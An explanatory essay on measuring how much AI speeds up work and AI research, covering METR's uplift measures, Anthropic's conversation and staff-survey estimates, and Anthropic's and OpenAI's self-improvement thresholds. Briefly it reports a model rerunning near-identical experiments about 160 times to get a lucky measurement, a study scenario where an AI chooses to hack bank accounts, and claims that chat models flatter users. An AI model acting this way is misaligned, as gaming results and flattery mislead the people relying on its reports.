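METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) gives names to the two calculations and adds a third:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is the time that people's pre-AI work takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the same ratio for the work people choose to do once they have AI, including any that they do without using it.
- **Uplift in value** is the value of what they produce with AI divided by the value of what they produced before.

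METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer still spends four hours a day on each type of work.

| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
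| Old tasks | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.00 |
| New tasks | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 5.66 |

Uplift is 8 / 6, or +33%, on old tasks and 12 / 8, or +50%, on new tasks. METR supposes that value equals √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer needs some of both to produce any value. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.66, or +41%.

The uplift in value falls between the other two because the engineer could have chosen a different mix of work. With AI, the old tasks take 6 of the 8 hours, so the engineer could have done a third more of everything, or 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests, which would have raised value by 33%. The engineer chose 4 documents and 8 pull requests instead, which must be at least as valuable, so the uplift in value is at least 33%.

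The upper limit comes from the choice the engineer made before AI. Without AI, the new tasks would have taken 12 hours, so an 8-hour day had room for two-thirds of them, or 2⅔ documents and 5⅓ pull requests. The engineer preferred to do 4 of each, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds as much as the new one. The new day is therefore worth at most 50% more than the old one.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove this for any number of tasks. If task j takes t⁰ⱼ hours without AI and t¹ⱼ with it, and people do x⁰ⱼ of it before AI and x¹ⱼ after, then

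Σ t⁰ⱼx⁰ⱼ / Σ t¹ⱼx⁰ⱼ ≤ uplift in value ≤ Σ t⁰ⱼx¹ⱼ / Σ t¹ⱼx¹ⱼ

Economists have known the result since 1924 from studying the cost of living. The hours a task takes correspond to its price, and the working day corresponds to the budget. When prices fall unevenly, a statistician can measure the change with the basket of goods that people used to buy (a Laspeyres index) or the one they buy now (a Paasche index). The old basket understates the benefit because it leaves out what people gain by buying more of what has become cheap. The new basket overstates it because people wouldn't have bought those quantities at the old prices.

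The gap between the measures widens as AI improves. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Uplift is then 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. A company could truthfully report any of these figures for the same engineer.

### When the ordering fails

The proof assumes that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks, which they can't do if they misjudge where AI helps. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Suppose METR's engineer wrongly believes that AI is best at documents, and so writes seven documents and two pull requests a day. These take 8 hours with AI and would take 9 without, so uplift on new tasks is 12.5%, below the 33% on old tasks. Value falls from 4 to √(7 × 2) = 3.74, a loss of 6%, even though AI hasn't slowed down any task.

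People may also choose tasks for reasons other than today's output, such as practising with a new tool or following company policy. METR researcher Kwa (2026) suggests they may be writing more code because it has become more fun.

The proof also assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If the engineer's employer needs exactly four documents and four pull requests a day, AI frees two hours but the uplift in value is zero, while the uplift on old tasks is still 33%. The engineer may enjoy the free hours, but the uplift in value doesn't count them.

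### Work that people do because it is cheap

METR calls an extreme case of task substitution a "Cadillac task", one that a person does only because it takes little effort with AI. Either Cunningham or Whitfill began building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. The apps would have taken months to build by hand, but this person had built almost none before, even with earlier AI tools, which suggests that they weren't worth much effort.

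Suppose the consultant can now make a client dashboard in 1 hour instead of 10, and so makes five a month after previously making none. Uplift on old tasks leaves out the dashboards, while the new-task calculation gives a saving of 5 × 9 = 45 hours a month. The real gain depends on how much time each dashboard was worth. Say the consultant would have spent up to 5 hours on the most useful one, then 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the others. Together they are worth 15 hours and take 5 hours to make, so the gain is 10 hours a month.

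Economists would draw this as a demand curve, which shows how many dashboards the consultant would make depending on how many hours each one takes. The real gain is the area under the curve between the old hours per dashboard and the new. The other two measures replace that area with a rectangle by multiplying the hours saved per dashboard by either the old number of dashboards (zero) or the new number (five). For a Cadillac task, using the new number can overstate the real gain by any factor.

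Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the connections between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa also points out that such work has a minimum value, because if people choose sensibly, an hour they spend on it should be worth at least an hour of their ordinary work. Most people get a speed-up of less than 25 times on these tasks, so each hour of unaided work that the AI replaces is worth at least 1/25 of an ordinary hour.

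This could make a large difference to Deng's results. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and said that the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of that person's estimated unaided time. Suppose someone with the same pattern used AI to do 40 hours' worth of unaided work in 10 hours. They would have done about 21 of those 40 hours of work anyway. AI multiplied the value of their output by 2.1 if the rest was worthless, and by 4 if it was as valuable as their usual work. The transcripts don't show which figure is closer to the true gain.

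Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks may partly explain why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

### From conversations to the whole economy

In their main study, Tamkin and McCrory asked Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that, on average, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and that AI cut the time by about 80%. The estimated saving was 20% for checking diagnostic images and about 95% for compiling information from reports.

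The estimates leave out the time people spend on the task after they close the chat. A 90-minute task with an 80% saving takes 18 minutes. If the user then spends half an hour checking and correcting the answer, the task takes 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. The researchers acknowledge this and note that randomised trials have typically found smaller savings.

They then used Hulten's theorem, an economic approximation, to scale the savings up to the United States economy. Each task adds its share of total wages multiplied by the natural logarithm of its time savings factor. Behind the logarithm is an assumption that when a task's cost falls by 1%, people do 1% more of it. METR summarises the calculation in one line. People regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of wages, and an 80% saving is a factor of 5, so

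productivity gain ≈ 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 17%

Anthropic assumed that adoption would take ten years, which makes the gain about 1.8 percentage points a year, enough to roughly double recent growth in US labour productivity. It also assumed that models would never improve, so the figure isn't a forecast.

The choice among METR's three measures matters here too. If workers did exactly the same tasks as before, they would need 0.89 + 0.11 / 5 = 0.912 of the time, an uplift of about 10%. If they kept spending 11% of their time on the tasks that AI speeds up, uplift on the new tasks would be 0.89 + 0.11 × 5 = 1.44, or 44%. The 17% lies between these figures. Which of the three is closest to the gain in value depends on how useful the extra work is.

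METR thinks the 11% is probably too high, because each item on the list of tasks it comes from covers many different jobs. One item for translators is reading written materials, such as legal documents or news reports, and rewriting them in another language. Claude may well translate a paragraph five times as fast without speeding up all of a translator's work fivefold. The list is of tasks that people did before AI, which by itself might make the result too low.

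For example, suppose a translator used to spend 1 hour a week on simple paragraphs and 9 hours on contracts. AI does the paragraphs five times as fast and doesn't help with the contracts. The same work now takes 9.2 hours instead of 10, so it is 1.09 times as fast overall. But every conversation Anthropic sees is about a simple paragraph, so its method applies the factor of 5 to all 10 hours. If every item on the list were like this, the gain for the economy would be 0.11 × ln 1.09, or about 1%, instead of 17%. The translator might also take on many more paragraphs now that they take less time, but the value of those is uncertain, as with the dashboards.

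### Correcting for failures and bottlenecks

Anthropic revised the calculation in January 2026. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, used a million Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and a million records from businesses that connect Claude to their own software. They had Claude assess whether it had succeeded at each task, and it rated 67% of the conversations and 49% of the business records as successes. They multiplied each task's gain by its success rate.

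| Assumption | Added productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Gains reduced for failed tasks | 1.2 (chats), 1.0 (business) |
| Tasks that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest | 0.7–0.9 |
| Both of these | 0.8 (chats), 0.6 (business) |
| Workers can shift easily to the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2–2.6 |
| Original method, counting even very rare tasks | about 5 |

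The correction for failures may be too small. It treats a failed task as one where AI saved nothing, but a failed attempt also wastes time. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 20 with it, and AI succeeds two times in three. After a failure, the person has spent 20 minutes and still has 100 minutes of work left. The average is 20 + 100 / 3 = 53 minutes, a factor of 1.9, while multiplying ln 5 by two-thirds implies a factor of 2.9. Appel and colleagues defend their method for tasks made of several parts, where workers use AI only for the parts it does well. In that case, failures would waste little time.

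The last row of the table is a reason for caution about the first. With a larger sample, the researchers had to decide how common a task had to be to count. They chose a cut-off of 200 conversations in a million because it reproduced their earlier result, so the second 1.8 doesn't independently confirm the first. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations gives about 5. They disclose this in a footnote, but the choice of cut-off changes the result more than the correction for failures does.

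Anthropic's reports from March and June 2026 describe how people use Claude but don't update the 1.8 figure. The June report, Anthropic (2026), explains that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because Claude's users increasingly give it long tasks to do on its own. The minutes someone spends in a chat are a poor measure of a task that an agent works on for hours while the person does something else.

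### Checking the judge against a randomised trial

Deng suggests testing the method against a randomised trial. In a trial designed like METR's, the judge would estimate the unaided time for every task, including those that developers had done without AI.

Suppose tasks take an average of 10 hours in the no-AI arm and 5 hours in the AI arm, so the true factor is 2. If the judge estimates that tasks in both arms would take an average of 15 hours without AI, it calculates a factor of 15 / 5 = 3. Tasks in the no-AI arm actually took 10 hours, so the judge's estimates are 1.5 times too high, and dividing 3 by 1.5 gives the correct factor of 2.

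The trial would also show whether the judge makes the same error in both arms, which no comparison with human guesses can do. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more code for similar tasks when they could use AI, and a judge might count the extra code as extra work. If it estimates 15 hours for tasks in the no-AI arm and 20 for those in the AI arm, the difference must come from the finished work or chance, because the coin toss made the tasks alike on average. The judge's factor would be 20 / 5 = 4, and dividing by 1.5 would still leave it too high, at 2.7. Researchers would have to correct the estimates for the AI arm separately.

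A judge that passed this test could estimate time savings for thousands of sessions at little cost. Researchers would need to repeat the test for other kinds of work and for new AI tools, which may be difficult because METR has already found that many developers no longer want to work without AI. A short trial with well-paid participants might be enough, since it would only need to correct the judge, not measure the uplift of a whole workforce.

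Even a perfectly calibrated judge would estimate only how many hours the work would have taken without AI. If developers in a trial choose their tasks before each one is randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, the trial leaves out much of the work that people take on because AI has made it easier. Timing that work also doesn't measure its value. Deng suggests measuring the value by asking developers how much more valuable AI makes their output.

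## Asking people how much the AI contributed

A survey can reach hundreds of workers in a few weeks, and it doesn't require transcripts or a control condition without AI. But the workers have to imagine their jobs without the AI, and the question "How much more productive does AI make you?" doesn't specify what they should imagine.

### Four questions that sound alike

In early 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their productivity gain from AI at about 4x, but the company's report didn't make clear what they meant. In response, Ryan Greenblatt distinguished four notions of productivity uplift in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A single consultant could truthfully give a different number for each notion.

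| Notion | Question | Consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serial labour acceleration | How many times faster would you have to work at everything, without AI, to be as useful as you are now? | 2.5 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | How many people like you, without AI, would be as useful as you are now? | 3.1 |
| Current work acceleration | How many times longer would last week's work have taken without AI? | 4.5 |
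| Fraction of work done by AI | What share of the work did the AI do? | 90% |

Suppose that last week the consultant spent 20 hours with clients, 15 hours on six reports and 5 hours on five dashboards. Without the assistant, the reports would have taken 60 hours and the dashboards 100. The whole week's work would therefore have taken 180 hours (20 + 60 + 100) instead of 40, or 4.5 times as long.

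The firm doesn't value the dashboards that highly, though. It would give up only 20 hours of the consultant's unaided time to have them, so the whole week's output is worth 20 + 60 + 20 = 100 unaided hours. A consultant without AI would have to work 100 / 40 = 2.5 times as fast to produce the same value in a 40-hour week. If the firm hired more consultants instead, and each had to spend 8 of their 40 hours keeping the others informed, it would need 100 / 32 ≈ 3.1 of them. Greenblatt likewise considers it much less useful to multiply the staff by some number than to multiply everyone's speed by the same number.

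The 90% is the assistant's share of the words, which is as poor a guide to speed as a share of code.

A reader who commented on Redwood Research's post called the last two notions "relatively useless", because they leave out how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. They are indeed poor measures of value, as the dashboards show. But the consultant can answer the question about last week's work by going through a list of real tasks, whereas answering the question about working faster at everything means imagining a situation nobody has been in.

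### METR's survey of technical workers

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and published the results in May. It asked one question about speed and three about value, meaning whatever the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. For value, METR asked how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. It also asked for a fraction of the value, which it intended to be roughly the reciprocal of the answer in months.

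The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. METR had expected task substitution to make the speed figure higher than the value figure, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. For example, someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would take 30 times as long without AI, and gets no help from AI on anything else, has a speed-up of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9.

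The differences among the answers to the three value questions are harder to explain. The months and fraction questions should have given matching answers but didn't. The number of copies should have been higher than the number of months, because copies have to coordinate, but it wasn't clearly higher. Respondents probably didn't think through how the questions differ as carefully as METR had.

METR also asked the same question about three dates. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The rise from 1.3 to 2 is about as large as the spread in answers to differently worded questions about value in the same month. A company that changed its wording from one year to the next could therefore mistake the effect of the new wording for a year of progress.

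People also gave the 1.3 figure from memory. It is close to the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial perceived in early 2025, when AI was in fact slowing them down. People may accurately remember what they believed at the time and still be wrong about how AI affected their work.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew about the trial and so gave more accurate answers. They may also have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. If reading about one experiment can lower people's answers, a company that surveys its staff before and after such a result becomes well known may see reported gains fall for reasons unrelated to the AI.

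To test the highest claims, METR looked closely at seven people who had put their gain at 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. Two had public work METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described results that didn't fit METR's sense of what AI agents could do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. The other two gave too little information to judge.

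Seven extreme answers have almost no effect on a median of 349. The check is more useful as a sign that some people overstate their gains, but METR checked only the highest answers, so it could not have found anyone who understated them. METR also acknowledges that its judgments about these cases could be biased.

The sample is another weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have thought more about AI than most, or have unusual views on it. About two-thirds of the respondents gave at least one answer that METR's checks flagged as odd, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100%. METR removed only the ten worst cases. Most of its main results didn't depend on how strict this cutoff was, although the median for speed did.

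METR also asked respondents how much of a month's salary they would give up to keep AI tools for that month, and the median answer was 29%. This is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence, since employers get most of the benefit of their workers' output and some people named more than their whole salary. For next time, METR suggests taking away some respondents' AI for a month, so that respondents have a reason to answer carefully.

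### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work, with a productivity gain of 50%. They recalled using it in 28% of their work a year earlier, with a gain of 20%. They also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done without Claude.

Anthropic published its questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, so readers can see what the 50% means. Respondents chose from options such as "I get 40-60% more done in the same time". "More done" could refer to lines of code, finished tasks or useful results, so an engineer who made five dashboards nobody needed could honestly report getting more done. A separate question about output gave lines of code, documents and plots as examples, with a warning that lines of code aren't always a good measure.

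The list had six options for a gain and only one for a loss, which may have suggested that a gain was the normal answer. Its highest option was "more than 100%", which 14% of respondents chose. Someone who had slightly more than doubled their output would tick the same box as someone who had quadrupled it. If everyone in that group had gained 300% and the analyst counted each of them as 110%, the average would be about 27 percentage points too low. The survey therefore can't show whether a company has a few extraordinary users.

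The question about work that nobody would otherwise have done is better, because it is directly about a counterfactual baseline. It also helps to interpret the 50%. Suppose an employee completes 150 units of work instead of 100. Going by the averages, about 0.59 × 0.27 = 16% of the work, or 24 units, would never have happened without Claude. The employee or a colleague would presumably have done the other 26 extra units later. The gain is 26% if the 24 units are worthless and 50% if they are as valuable as the rest. This estimate is rough, because multiplying two averages ignores how the answers vary together, but it narrows down what the headline figure could mean.

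Anthropic points out that the 50% roughly agrees with a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer when its engineering staff adopted Claude Code. But both figures could be too high if people were producing more code of less value. The rise in pull requests also comes only from a before-and-after comparison.

About half of the respondents answered a general post on the company's internal messaging system, and the rest replied to direct messages, which went to 207 people and had a 31% response rate. Enthusiasts and critics may have been more eager to reply than people with no strong opinion. The first question asked for the respondent's name, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated how much its product helped them.

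### Who gets the credit

When a survey asks what share of the work the AI did, the answers also depend on how much credit people think a machine can deserve. He and colleagues found that 155 office workers gave an AI less credit than a human colleague for writing half of a text. They asked the same kind of question about many other contributions. The table shows some of the scores, which range from −3 (the respondent is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author).

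| What the partner did | AI | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Elaborated on existing ideas | −1.17 | −0.69 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote the full text | 2.05 | 2.70 |

The type of contribution mattered most to respondents. They gave much more credit for contributions to content, such as new ideas, than for contributions to form, such as better organisation. For new ideas, the difference in credit between the AI and the colleague was small enough to be due to chance.

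Taking the initiative affected credit mainly for the AI. An AI that wrote a complete text on request scored 1.85, compared with 2.48 for one that wrote it unasked. A colleague who wrote the text on request scored 2.47. Some respondents said the person deserves credit for prompting the AI, directing it and answering for the result. Others considered effort, which they attributed to people but not to machines.

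These are reasonable views about authorship, but they make credit a poor measure of what the AI contributed. The words and ideas in each scenario were the same whether they came from the AI or the colleague. An employer who asked staff to divide the credit for their reports would probably get a lower figure for the AI than for a human assistant who had done the same work. The size of the gap may differ elsewhere, since all the respondents worked for one technology company and judged imaginary cases.

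### Who gets the blame

Newer experiments measure how people assign responsibility for harm. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 participants in total. The studies described a bank's two-member lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without revealing which member was at fault. Participants rated the human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another person.

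This held even when participants imagined that they were the human member. In one study, they gave themselves 56 points when working with an AI and 45 when working with a person. The researchers suggest this is because people think an AI has less freedom to choose what it does. Participants' ratings of the AI's autonomy fit this explanation, but their ratings of whether it had a mind did not account for the effect.

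*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) found the opposite when its story gave the AI a choice. A user told an AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user instead told the AI to hack the accounts, they rated the AI at 62 and the user at 82. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the person did the hacking, participants judged the person more causal than the AI for the same act.

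The two sets of results are compatible if people blame whoever they think was free to choose. In the bank story, nobody knows who chose what, so people assume the human did. Answers to "Who was responsible?" therefore depend on how much the survey reveals about who made the decision.

Carro and Lagnado also asked how likely the loss would have been without each party. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants thought removing the user or the AI would make about the same difference, yet they blamed the user far more. Responsibility as ordinary people judge it is therefore different from marginal contribution, and a researcher can't calculate one from the other. Mentioning the AI's developer also lowered the user's causal rating but not the AI's.

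### What pushes the answers up or down

Even people who want to report the AI's contribution accurately may not remember it. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people thought of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to remember where the ideas and the sentences had come from.

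| Where the idea came from | Who wrote the sentence | Correctly remembered the idea's source |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92% |
| Person | AI | 64% |
| AI | Person | 38% |
| AI | AI | 79% |

When people had written up an AI's idea in their own words, they usually remembered the idea as their own, so the 38% is worse than guessing. They also credited the AI with about 36% of the ideas they had thought of themselves but let it write up. Suppose the consultant writes up ten of the assistant's ideas, and the assistant writes up ten of the consultant's. At these rates, the consultant would later credit the assistant with about 3.8 + 3.6 = 7.4 of the 20 ideas, instead of ten. If the assistant writes up nearly everything, as in the consultant's report, its share of the ideas could instead seem too high.

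Participants also overestimated how often they had remembered sources correctly, by 12 percentage points for ideas, so they would have had little reason to doubt a wrong answer on a survey.

Ye notes that AI can shape small decisions without people recognising it, and people who saw CoTrace's analysis of their own conversations lowered their estimates of how much they had done. Tuor (2026), in *Dead Cognitions*, argues that chat models make the AI's contribution even harder to notice by doing the thinking and then complimenting users on their insights. If that is common, the people who rely on a model most may be among the worst judges of how much it contributes.

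People may also hide their use of AI. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI's advice when the manager evaluating them could see how much they used it. They expected lower scores for relying on it, and those who later evaluated other workers gave lower scores for it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which people gave up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model for a task. Both experiments suggest that workers have a reason to understate how much they use AI, though neither tested answers to a productivity survey.

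At a company that sells AI, a survey with names attached may instead encourage employees to exaggerate how much the AI contributed. Comparing its results with those of a named survey at, say, a newspaper is therefore risky, even if the questions are identical.

Other errors mostly inflate productivity estimates. People count the time AI saves on work they would never have done by hand, and enthusiasts may be more likely to respond. METR notes that surveys have tended to show larger gains than experiments. But most of the comparable experiments used AI from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, so better AI could explain part of the difference. METR knows of only one study that measured both the real and the reported gain for the same people, which is its own first trial.

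The upward and downward errors may not cancel out. Forgetting where an idea came from mainly affects answers about who contributed what, while counting low-value work mainly affects answers about speed. The same survey could therefore understate the AI's share of the ideas and overstate the time it saved.

### What surveys are still good for

A survey with a constant bias can still measure change. If METR's respondents always overstate the multiplier by half, the true figures behind 1.3 and 2 are about 0.87 and 1.33. Either way, the multiplier grew by about 54% over the year. But the bias may not stay constant. As AI gets cheaper and faster, people may take on more work of little value, and their answers to a question about speed would then overstate the gain by more each year.

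Keeping the wording fixed also isn't enough if different people answer each time. METR would like to survey the same participants again. It could then compare their forecast of 2.5 for March 2027 with what they report that month, and see whether the people who forecast the highest values also reported the highest.

Surveys can cover far more kinds of work than trials. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* reports on 1,106 employed American adults. Among workers who do each task, the share using AI for it ranged from 25% for maintaining records to 57% for designing systems and software. Workers said they saved time on 37% of the tasks where AI did part of the work, and on 53% of those where it did most or all of it. It is easier for workers to judge whether a task got quicker than by how much, so these answers are more trustworthy than an estimate such as "3 times faster", but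 they don't show how much time AI saved across the economy.

Some work has become hard to study except by asking people about it, including the tasks that developers held back from METR's follow-up trial. Researchers can also use a survey to ask whether AI has changed what people work on, which a trial with a fixed list of tasks doesn't measure.

To track AI research inside a company, METR recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become. These respondents may have less of a stake in the answer, and they see what the team delivers rather than how busy one person feels. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand exactly what each notion of uplift means than a representative sample. These employees might still share the company's enthusiasm, so Greenblatt would ideally have an outside organisation ask the questions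 in the same way at every AI company.

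## How an AI company judges whether AI is speeding up its own research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of safety rules, describes a level of research automation by which the company plans to have stronger protections in place. To decide whether its models have reached that level, Anthropic has to judge how much of its own progress is due to AI. It can't run a trial to find out, because there is no equivalent company working without AI to compare it with.

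### A threshold that counts only AI's part

A model can cross the threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI progress could speed up dramatically because AI is automating the research, for instance so that two years of progress take one. To test for such a doubling, Anthropic needs to know the AI-attributable acceleration, which is the part of a speed-up that comes from AI doing research rather than from more staff, more computing power or people's own ideas.

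In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that it singles out AI's contribution because it wants to detect a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. A company that buys twice as many chips may also improve its models faster, but that speed-up doesn't lead to further speed-ups in the same way. A threshold based on the overall pace of progress would count both.

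The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company's August 2026 report on how far AI might speed up its own research. In the most extreme case, a year of automated research would be like scaling up AI by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as a possible early warning. Before that happens, it plans to be keeping central logs of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for threats, and to have completed ambitious projects to protect itself against the best-resourced attackers. If Anthropic underestimates how much AI contributes to its progress, those protections could come too late.

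Anthropic first checks whether progress has sped up for any reason. It reasons that if progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. This check can miss AI's contribution when progress would otherwise have slowed. Suppose a lab's models improve by 10 points a year on some index. The easy ideas run out, and the pace would fall to 5 points without AI, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been, even though the trend is a straight line. Something like this may be happening, since Anthropic wrote in September that its use of recent models had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress".

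The lab in this example wouldn't cross the threshold, because the August report defines the doubling as one "beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates", and 10 points a year is no faster than before. That definition is defensible if the aim is to catch runaway progress, but it means that a steady trend is poor evidence that AI contributes little.

Leaving out computing power has a drawback too, because it understates the total speedup. METR researcher Kwa gives an example in which a lab's computing power grows eightfold in two years, while AI helps as much as if everyone worked 3.5 times as fast. Research then moves 5.1 times as fast. Computing power accounts for a factor of 2.55 and AI for a factor of 2, so AI has only just doubled the pace of research. Anyone outside the lab who has to prepare for its next model must deal with the full 5.1-fold speedup.

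### OpenAI's baselines

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Threshold | What the company compares | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Pace of AI progress, counting only AI's part | The pace before AI sped it up |
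| OpenAI, High | Help each researcher gets, equal to a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Time to produce a new generation of models, cut to a fifth for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |

A model also reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, whatever the effect on the pace.

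Fixing the year avoids the "boiling frog" problem of a rising baseline. Researchers in 2024 already had AI assistants, so the High threshold counts only help beyond what those assistants gave. It also measures help to individual researchers rather than the overall pace of research, which a shortage of chips could keep slow even if every researcher had an excellent assistant.

The Critical threshold requires the model to cause the improvement, but the comparison with 2024 also includes the effects of everything else that has changed. Suppose a generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024, and extra computing power alone would now cut that to ten. If AI cuts it further to four, the lab is working five times as fast as in 2024, but AI accounts for only a 2.5-fold speedup. Someone has to decide whether that meets the threshold, and *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*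 objects that OpenAI makes such decisions alone. The paper also reports that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card for which OpenAI used no outside evaluators.

### A steeper trend, and who caused it

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it found that its models had been improving faster than before. It measures this by combining scores from hundreds of benchmarks into one number per model, using item response theory, which Riedl and Weidmann applied to people working with AI. It then fits one straight line to the scores of its best models before a chosen date and another to the scores of those after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. Anthropic tried three dates and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

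If the earlier trend was 10 points a year, the later one was between about 19 and 43. The range is wide partly because the later trend is based on only a few models. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, so its score was also uncertain. A jump in scores can also come from a single discovery, even if research in general isn't getting faster.

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI hadn't doubled the pace.

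Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI available at the time. Anthropic considers their accounts its most direct evidence, but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are commercially or scientifically sensitive. It shared more of those details with outside reviewers.

The interviews are better evidence of who had the ideas than of how soon the ideas led to advances. Suppose a researcher has an idea in March and needs 20 experiments to prove it works. With AI writing the code, these take one month instead of three. The idea is entirely the researcher's, but the advance arrives two months earlier because of AI. Researchers may also forget that an idea came from an AI, as people often did in the memory experiment.

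The trend reflects older models, because any AI help that went into building Mythos Preview came from its predecessors. Anthropic points out that even if those models had caused the speed-up, this would be evidence about them and not about the model it was assessing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks this reasoning is backwards, because if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, the stronger one should speed it up even more. He calls the issue fairly minor. The timing is a good reason not to use the trend to measure Mythos Preview's effect, but it is no reason to expect that effect to be small.

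In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, credit became harder to assign once the company had reconstructed the full timeline.

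These checks are a useful warning against taking enthusiastic reports at face value. But Anthropic checked only claims of large contributions, as it acknowledges, which are more likely to be revised down than up, and it didn't look for contributions that staff had underrated. The model can also speed up research considerably by carrying out someone else's approach. The follow-ups are therefore better evidence of whether the model can replace a researcher than of how much faster it makes one.

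**Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up research by the same factor.** Technical staff estimated how many times more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about 4. (The geometric mean of 2 and 8 is √(2 × 8) = 4, while their ordinary average is 5.) Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It thought a doubling would require a productivity uplift roughly ten times as large.

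Anthropic based its decision mainly on its experience of using Mythos Preview every day, rather than on any of these four. That experience convinced the company that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, the model had finished making a program faster, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the employees, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't hold those discussions.

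A company that checks only the answers it finds too high will tend to end up with lower answers. The argument from daily experience also has a gap. Anthropic considers it unlikely that a model could double progress without being able to replace many senior researchers, unless it had extreme abilities in some narrow area that mattered. Whether that's true depends on how much faster the researchers would have to work, and Anthropic and Greenblatt disagree widely about this.

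### From faster researchers to faster progress

Greenblatt starts from serial labour acceleration, the notion of uplift that asks how many times faster everyone would have to work without AI to be equally useful. He treats research as the product of labour and computing power for experiments:

research speed = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

The exponents on labour and computing power add up to 1, so doubling both doubles the speed of research. If only labour speeds up, computing power limits the gain. For example, making labour 4 times as fast makes research 4^0.55 ≈ 2.1 times as fast.

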